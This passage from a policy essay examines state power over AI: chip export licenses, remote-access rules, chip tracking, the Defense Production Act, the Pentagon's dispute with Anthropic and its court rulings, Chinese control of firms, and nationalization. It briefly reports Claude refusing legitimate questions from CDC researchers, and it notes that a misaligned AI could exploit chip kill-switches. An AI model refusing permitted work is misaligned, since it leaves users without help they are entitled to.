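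The Huawei figures show fast growth, but they don't show that export controls caused it, since China had its own reasons to want a domestic supplier. They also count processors without measuring how powerful each one is. The objection is stronger against a ban on selling chips than against a ban on selling tools. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has a strong reason to buy from Huawei, whereas limits on tools restrict how many chips Huawei can have made. The satellite precedent still applies to the toolmakers, which could start redesigning their machines to avoid American technology.

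### Licenses for chip sales

US policy on selling finished chips to China has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it promised to license sales. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the restriction "a negotiating chip" in trade talks, where the United States wanted rare-earth minerals. A government that can block exports can trade permission for concessions, but each such trade makes the control less useful as a safeguard because the other side learns that it is negotiable.

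In December 2025 President Trump went further and said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25 percent fee. His administration argued that American sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, called advanced chips "the one thing holding China back in AI", according to CNA's *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department reviews license applications case by case instead of presuming it will deny them.

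Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked the US Commerce Department for permission to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers, and it approved 879,868, or about 26 percent, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military.

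Hardly any of these chips seem to have arrived. None had shipped by May, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Beijing may be partly responsible. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that as early as December 2025, Chinese regulators were considering limits on H200 purchases and might also require buyers to invest in Chinese chips. Nvidia also says its licenses came with strict conditions. Because either government could stop a sale, the low shipments are a poor measure of American power. Many of the sales might have failed even if Washington had attached no conditions.

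The Commerce Department also has limited capacity to process export license applications. In the summer of 2025, its backlog was the worst in more than 30 years, and important posts were empty in the offices that handle exports to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. Sales can't go ahead while applications sit unanswered, even if the government has decided to allow them.

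### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how slowly the US can respond to suspected evasion of its chip export controls. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether the company had diverted Nvidia chips to China. It had bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which takes the sum from Bloomberg's review of trade records. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

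In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list the next month, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Commerce agents pursued the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and Commerce then handed it to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to *The New York Times* as cited by Lau and colleagues. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List until November 23, 2026. Companies on the list need a license to receive American exports and can usually expect a refusal. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025.

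Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, so the listing can't have prevented many direct sales by Nvidia. The request for records may have done more, since Nvidia acted within weeks of it. The listing probably leaves only a small gap for resellers. McGuire saw a loophole there because Commerce had left out a footnote that extends a listing to foreign-made goods containing American technology, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. But a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

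The delay was the more serious problem, because listing Megaspeed did not remove the chips already in its data centers. Malaysia has said it will tell its data centers not to host or serve any of the seven companies, which would affect the use of existing chips. Washington therefore depends on Malaysia's government for part of the listing's effect.

### Renting chips abroad

A company can use chips without owning them. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it didn't say whether the rule covered renting out computing time. Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia, where Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

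A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts remote access to AI chips. Exporters need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", which adds up the power of all the chips involved. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule covers clusters far below that size.

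The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data center operator in Malaysia may need a license to switch existing chips from local customers to a Chinese developer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators who already rent out more than the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. A Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by having another company rent the chips and train the model for it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license regardless of use, unless the recipient is an American company whose supplier files monthly reports.

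The rule's legal basis is uncertain. As with the Fable 5 directive, Commerce is using an export law to control a service. It had previously advised that renting out computing capacity, like remote use of software, was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Commerce had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress never passed it. BIS now says that its 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along, which a court might not accept.

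Enforcement depends on what data center operators know about their customers. A Chinese company can rent computing power through a subsidiary or an intermediary, so exporters must ask foreign operators who owns their customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Operators who want more American chips have a reason to cooperate. But the Commerce Department will review license applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the officials who approved H200 sales could also approve large rentals.

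### Tracking chips after their sale

The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would direct Commerce to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of chips for government audits. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking can't work, although Nvidia hasn't shown that tracking works when a chip's owner is trying to deceive the software. Tracking could reveal that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese company is renting it in Malaysia, so it can't replace the rental rule.

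Sastry and colleagues describe a much stronger method. A small processor on each chip would hold a digital license that a regulator renews periodically, and if the license expired, the chip would slow down or stop. A government could then block the use of chips years after they were sold. But a large part of the world's computers would then have an off switch that a hacker or a misaligned AI system might learn to use. Sastry and colleagues think such a mechanism may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

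The third bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200, and restrict remote access to advanced chips. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated text that makes it permanent. The last committee chairman had cleared the three bills by December 4, but Congress still had to pass the defense bill that contains them. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the three bills will probably become law.

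Trump could permit sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in December 2025 because the export controls were regulations that his own administration could revise. A ban in law would move that decision from the president to Congress. The American state might have as much power over chips as before, but it would be harder for a president to trade that power away.

### Permits, electricity and local vetoes

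Chips also need a building and a power supply. A large data center can cost several billion dollars and needs permits and an allocation of electricity, so officials can delay it before construction starts. They keep some control after granting the permits, because a data center that loses its grid connection must stop when its backup generators run out of fuel. Power use can also help inspectors find hidden clusters. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity consumption.

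In the United States, much of this authority is local. Texas has paused grid approvals, and in November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. These decisions can block a project, but under the counterfactual test they show the power of voters and state officials, because their choices changed the outcome. If a county rejects a data center that the White House wants, the rejection is evidence against national power.

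A company that is refused permission to build a data center in one county can try another, so local vetoes reduce the national total only if suitable sites become scarce. If they do, the company may build abroad, where the U.S. government can still control the chips but not the building or its electricity. Local opposition could therefore leave the federal government with less power over AI than it had before.

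Scarcity could also help a national government that has sites and electricity to offer when localities refuse them. A company that can't find a site might accept security inspections or limits on use in return for federal land and a quick permit, which would give the government steering power. A bill that the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance on November 9 would change federal permitting and direct the federal energy regulator to protect households from the cost of supplying data centers. As described, it wouldn't give the federal government a say in what the data centers compute. A government that owns its national grid would be in a stronger position because it could attach conditions to grid connections.

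### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Suppose the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it has fallen by *r* multiplied by itself *t* times, so the time needed for a hundredfold fall is

*t* = ln 100 / ln *r*

A hundredfold fall takes about 4.2 years if *r* is 3, 2.6 years if *r* is 6 and 1.1 years if *r* is 60. If a model needs 75,000 H100 chips to train today, after such a fall 750 chips could train an equally capable model in the same number of weeks. That is roughly the size at which the November rental rule begins to require a license. Developers could get under the limit sooner by using fewer chips for longer.

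The slowest of these rates comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell almost threefold a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. It excludes most of the later gains from training models to reason.

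*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into a single capability score and compared the scores with training compute. It found that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about six each year, with estimates from 1 to 50. The range is wide because the method depends on measuring how much extra compute alone improves a model, and only three families of models had enough data for that.

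The rate of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. For each level of capability, the post tracked how quickly the least compute needed to reach it fell. One way of averaging the results gave about 60 times a year and another gave 16. In the discussion of the post, a critic noted that the detailed results ranged from about 1.2 to more than 19,000. He also suspected that two models that used compute inefficiently, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Without them, the higher average fell to 44 and the lower one stayed at 16, so he withdrew that objection, though he still considered the method unreliable. The post's forecast for the next year was 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

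In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher who worked on earlier estimates guesses a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

| Fall in compute per year | Source of the rate | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 years |
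| 20 times | MIRI, overall expectation | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, higher average | 1.1 years |

How quickly others catch up matters most for export controls, and MIRI tried to measure this. Its highest figure is too unreliable to plan around. But the threefold rate leaves out too much recent progress, so an official who wants to keep a capability rare should probably expect others to catch up in about two years.

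### Whether the frontier still needs the largest clusters

The calculation holds capability fixed, but the best models keep improving. Sastry and colleagues reply that the best models will continue to need more compute, even as last year's models get cheaper. If so, only a few companies can build them, and a government that controls large clusters can still stop those companies. This helps if the danger comes from being ahead, as in a military race, but not if a model is dangerous however it compares with others, as with one that can design a pathogen.

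Some evidence suggests that small developers gain less from better algorithms than large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. In one comparison, described by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a small amount of compute and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that amount. If this pattern holds, a hundredfold fall could take longer than the formula implies, because the gains are smaller for smaller training runs. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

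Followers can also depend on the leader to catch up. Distillation once reproduced 97 percent of a larger language model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute, but the larger model had to be trained first. Governments that controlled the largest clusters could therefore delay when the compute needed for a capability starts to fall, even if they couldn't slow the fall afterwards.

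As AI development requires less compute, governments could also monitor smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring has to cover more compute over time, or cover a large amount from the start. At a threshold of 75,000 chips, inspectors would visit a few companies, but at 750 they would have to visit many ordinary businesses and universities. Sastry and colleagues advise against regulating small-scale compute because of the harm to privacy and civil liberties, so a government can't lower the threshold indefinitely.

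An intelligence explosion could shorten all these times. If AI researchers made algorithmic progress ten times as fast, a fall that takes 4.2 years at the threefold rate would take five months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that safeguards designed for earlier technology could quickly become insufficient. But the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and test, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. If that remains true, the supply of chips would still limit how fast the AI researchers could work, and a government could slow them by limiting that supply.

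### Distributed training and the growing use of compute

Developers might also spread one training run over many smaller data centers. The chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, so companies usually put them close together, but in 2024 Sastry and colleagues expected that methods needing less communication could make distributed training more practical. Satellite images and power permits would then be less useful for finding training runs, since no single site would stand out. Export controls would lose less of their effect, because the developer would still have to buy or rent the same number of chips.

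The November rule accounts for this by adding up the computing power in "linked data centers" that share work. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H200s at each of 20 sites. Each site is under the limit, but if the sites train one model together, the rule counts all 14,000 chips. But each operator may see only its own 700 chips.

Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so their performance depends partly on the compute they use after training. A legal limit on training compute would not cover that later use. A copy of a finished model can also run on relatively few chips, so officials have little hope of finding every copy.

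Large-scale use of AI is much easier to detect than a training run, which needs the hardware only until the model is finished. A company that wants millions of AI workers has to run them on a great many chips every day and pay for the electricity. During the run-up to transformative AI and any intelligence explosion, a government that limited the company's chips or power would limit how much research those workers could do.

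In the automated economy, the same data centers would run much of the government's own work, so cutting off their electricity would also shut down its tax and police systems. Officials could avoid this by setting up separate computers for public services before they became dependent on the company's. Even then, metering electricity would show them only how much computing the company was doing, and they would need authority inside the company to decide what it computed.

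## Taking control of AI companies and projects

A government can get authority inside an AI company without owning it. For example, a defense department that owns no shares may decide who works on a project and who sees the results. Owners receive a company's profits and choose its directors, while the people who control it decide what it builds and for whom. Ownership usually brings control, but not always, as with the minister who had no way to check his state-owned project.

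The mildest way for a government to take control is a purchase contract that sets conditions on what the company supplies. Security rules go further and can require background checks for staff, guards at data centers and secrecy about research. A government can also compel a company to fill its orders first. It can seize the company and run it temporarily, or expropriate it, taking it permanently. Governments sometimes buy shares too, though often only for the income. Some people expect officials to rely on contracts, security rules and conditions without taking ownership, which they call soft nationalization.

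### American law on compelling and seizing companies

American officials need little legal authority to set contract terms, because any customer can do that. Supply-chain laws also let them bar a supplier from government systems if they consider it a security risk. A barred company can lose a lot of business, but the exclusion doesn't oblige it to make anything.

The main US law for taking control of AI companies and projects is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and require companies to accept defense orders and fill them ahead of others. The maximum penalty for willful disobedience is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. In 2023, President Biden used another part of the act to order developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

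The Defense Production Act works best when the government wants more of something a company already sells. Under Commerce Department regulations, a company may reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. An AI company could argue that a model without its usual limits on use is a different product. The government could reply that its power to allocate services is broader than its power to place priority orders. The act once let presidents requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

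A president who seizes a company without a statute authorizing it has a weak legal case. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Sawyer asked the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Truman had no power to seize the mills. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which later courts have often followed, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. A president who wanted control of an AI company would therefore look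 for an existing statute to interpret broadly, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June.

The steel companies got their mills back after 55 days and had lost little. An AI company would get its servers back too, but officials could have copied the weights in the meantime, and no judge could be sure that they had destroyed every copy.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, usually market value, when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so the government might owe a company money for copying its model weights even if it didn't take its servers. This requirement makes expropriation expensive but doesn't prohibit it. Google's parent company, for example, is worth more than a trillion dollars. Its AI division alone would cost less but would be hard to separate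 from the rest of the business.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested several of these powers. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

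Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, the company couldn't see the Pentagon's queries, alter the model or shut it down.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of what the administration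 now calls the Department of War, ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said his department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with any federal agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied both that Claude was too dangerous for the government to use and that the government couldn't do without it.

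Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that ban would have stopped Amazon and Google, both defense contractors, from renting Anthropic the computers it runs on.

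Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3 under two statutes. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 in a dispute involving two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems to reduce the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

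On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic and temporarily blocked Trump's order. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges, who weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Anthropic could then work with other agencies but not the Pentagon, and defense contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work, as MeriTalk reported.

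Lin made her decision permanent on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded its powers under section 3252. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government now accepted that Anthropic had no access to models it had delivered. The government was also still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, which is hard to explain if officials believed the company was a saboteur. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

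On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority required only that Hegseth's judgment be reasonable, and held that the 2018 act doesn't require malice. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin had discounted what appear to be the same incidents. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that he didn't object to Claude's use in the operation.

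The two courts could reach different results on malice because the statutes differ, although the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought both statutes require it. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the appeals court found "no causal connection" between the company's speech and the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court thought Hegseth acted because the contract negotiations failed.

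On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocks the government-wide ban.

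### Both sides' case, and what the Pentagon gained

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander has to know in advance that a tool will be available. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Michael testified that Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If so, the military might have had to reach a company executive by phone during an attack. Another argument is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in either use that Anthropic prohibited, so the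 Pentagon was defending its right to decide more than any plan it had announced.

These arguments justify changing suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with, but not punishing the old one. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government has conceded that this is equally true of other AI models, so on that reasoning it could exclude any AI company it fell out with. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send unprotected staff into a war zone would also be a supply chain risk. Anthropic's request for rehearing similarly warned that companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply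 Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026).

The Pentagon had little power to steer Anthropic itself. It threatened the company with the loss of its federal business and much of its private business, but Anthropic kept both restrictions. Because the restrictions were only contractual, the Pentagon could have ignored them without Anthropic noticing. That would have broken the contract, however, and the Pentagon would still have needed Anthropic for the next model, because Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one instead of updating it like ordinary software.

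The Pentagon had more influence over the market than over Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal to supply it within hours of its break with Anthropic. As long as several companies have comparable models, a government can get most of what it wants from whichever company accepts its terms, and the others see what happens to a company that refuses. If one company pulled far ahead, its model would become more valuable to the government, which could no longer get a comparable one elsewhere. Officials would then have a stronger reason to compel or seize the company.

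Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic came closest to real control, because losing its cloud providers could have closed the company within weeks, and it might well have given in. Judge Lin blocked Trump's order less than a month after he posted it, and later ruled that the contractor ban exceeded what Congress had authorized. The executive's power to steer Anthropic therefore depended on whether judges would act quickly. If AI progress accelerates enough, a ruling that takes a month may come too late.

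### China's control over private companies

The Chinese government can also direct the country's AI companies without owning them, and it faces fewer legal obstacles. Company law requires firms to accommodate Communist Party branches, and a 2017 law requires organizations to assist state intelligence work. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

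Informal pressure probably matters more than any of these. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share offering of Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. No Chinese court was likely to overrule them. A Chinese company that refused the army two uses of its model could expect similar treatment. Its managers know this, so they would seldom let a disagreement get that far.

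China therefore seems better able to steer its companies than the United States is to steer its own. But it still depends on them for engineers and investment, and although the party could replace any leading entrepreneur within a day, it would struggle to replace their expertise. Private investment in the technology sector fell after the crackdown, and in February 2025 President Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and the founder of DeepSeek, to encourage them.

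### Whether governments will take over completely

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a takeover in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that some form of government AGI project, which he called "The Project", would exist by 2027 or 2028. He thought no government would let start-ups with poor security control a technology that could decide wars, and he imagined a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He also thought the companies' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, so his prediction didn't depend on the state owning them. By December 2026 the US government had blocked a model and blacklisted a company, but had not taken over any AI company.

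A more general argument is that states take control of any technology that shifts the balance of power once they recognize its importance, as they did with nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. A company can't easily resist the government that has jurisdiction over its staff and buildings. Control might also begin informally, with two officials visiting each frontier company and asking it to keep them informed. The company would probably agree, knowing how many laws the government could use if it refused. This argument fits Anthropic's quick compliance with the June directive better than it fits the company's refusal in February.

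People who expect soft nationalization agree that officials will want more control as AI becomes more important to national security, partly because of the race with China, but they doubt that officials will need to own the companies to get it. American policymakers have favored private competition since the 1980s and credit it with the country's lead in AI. Frontier companies and their investors would fight expropriation in court and in Congress. On this view, the government will add one measure after another over several years and will expropriate companies only if everything else fails.

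This disagreement depends largely on how worried officials become, and when. Legal costs or a fall in share prices would hardly deter a government that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage within months. Officials can already act quickly when alarmed, but in 2026 they were alarmed by a hacking bypass and a contract clause. Neither case shows that they would recognize an intelligence explosion inside a company that had released nothing.

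There is also disagreement about whether staff would stay after a takeover. A state can seize servers and weights, but it can't force researchers to do good work, and many would have other job offers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google. This suggests that some staff would object to a seizure even at a rival company. In the run-up to transformative AI, the project could lose its lead if they left. Once AI systems do most AI research, most of the project's value would be in its weights and data centers, so the government would have less to lose by driving people away. It would still need some of them to check what the systems were doing.

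Ownership would give the state powers that contracts can't easily provide, such as dismissing directors, ending service to paying customers and moving all the compute to one project without negotiating. But much of this is possible without ownership. In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five trailing companies' projects and sell most of their compute to the leader. A court might not accept that use of the act, but the scenario shows how much control a government could take while leaving the leading company in private hands.

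### The Manhattan Project and the railroads

People who predict a government takeover of AI often compare it with the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The Army owned the factories but relied on companies such as DuPont to build and run them, while the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. Despite the project's secrecy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed designs to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos.

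When the US government started the Manhattan Project, there was no atomic industry to seize and no customer except the state. If it took over AI companies, it would have to either withdraw or keep running products that hundreds of millions of people already use. It could instead build a separate public project, but that would start far behind because private investment in AI far exceeds federal nondefense spending on it.

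The wartime takeover of the railroads is a closer match in this respect. In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, President Wilson took over most of the country's railroads, which had failed to clear severe congestion on the way to eastern ports. He had the authority that Truman later lacked, because Congress had passed a law in 1916 that let the president seize transport in wartime. The Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran the lines as one system, mostly with experienced railroad managers. The government returned them in March 1920, and the takeover cost taxpayers more than $1 billion.

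The episode weakens the claim that American attitudes to private enterprise rule out a takeover. The country was no less capitalist in 1917, and it nationalized one of its largest industries within days. It also shows that a government can avoid the cost of expropriation by renting what it takes over. The government guaranteed each railroad company its average operating income over the three years before the takeover. A frontier AI company would reject that formula because its value lies in expected growth and its past income may be negative, so both sides would probably end up in court over the price.

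The railroad comparison is weaker on whether a seized AI company would keep advancing. The government mainly wanted the trains to do the same work with less congestion, whereas an AI company that only kept its current model running would fall behind within months. The railroad takeover suggests that a state can seize an industry and operate it, and the Manhattan Project suggests that a state can produce something new if it recruits willing experts in wartime. Neither case shows that a state can seize a private research organization and keep it inventing.

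### Arguments over public ownership

Some people want public ownership for reasons other than security. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have argued for "public AI", models that public institutions build and run for citizens alongside commercial ones. They worry mainly that a few companies answer to investors while making choices that affect everyone. A public model would give people an alternative whose purposes they could debate and vote on. Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released such a model, Apertus, in September 2025, and published its weights and training data.

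A public AI model gives a government some influence over AI without taking over a company. A ministry that can switch its hospitals to a public model can bargain with a foreign supplier, even if the public model is somewhat worse. A public model gives a government less influence over frontier AI. Apertus, one such model, was well behind the leading commercial models at release, and closing that gap would require far more compute and highly paid staff than most governments have been willing to fund. A state that wanted to decide how the most capable systems develop would therefore still have to deal with the companies that build them.

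Opponents worry about giving one institution so much power. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, is a longtime defender of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies without asking for approval. Public ownership of all frontier AI projects would go much further than requiring approval, because officials would choose every project. A state monopoly would also have no rivals making different choices that could expose its mistakes. The state would be regulating itself, and a safety agency might hesitate to shut down a project that the president had ordered.

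The Pentagon dispute partly supports this objection. Anthropic could refuse to support mass surveillance because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and other customers. The director of a state laboratory could resign rather than carry out the same order, but the president could then appoint a successor who would comply. Public ownership would give the government more control over AI, but voters would benefit only if courts and legislators could still restrain the officials in charge.

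## Taxing and sharing the gains

Most of what a government might do about AI costs money. The government has to pay engineers to test models and inspectors to count chips, and it owes the owners compensation if it seizes a company. A government that can't tax the income from AI will eventually struggle to pay for any of this.

Governments also gain power by giving revenue away. If AI takes most people's jobs and a public payment replaces their wages, whoever sets the payment has power over everyone who lives on it. Recipients can push back as long as their votes count. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for it. His popularity fell, and his successor won in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend. An official who didn't have to face voters could cut such a payment much more safely,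 especially if the government no longer needed its citizens' taxes.

### What happens to revenue when wages shrink

Rich countries get about half of their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, which fall mostly on wages. The US federal government depends even more on taxing labor. It collected about $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025, a third of it from payroll taxes and half from individual income taxes. The income tax also covers dividends and capital gains, so labor probably supplied about two-thirds of the total. The corporate income tax supplied less than a tenth.

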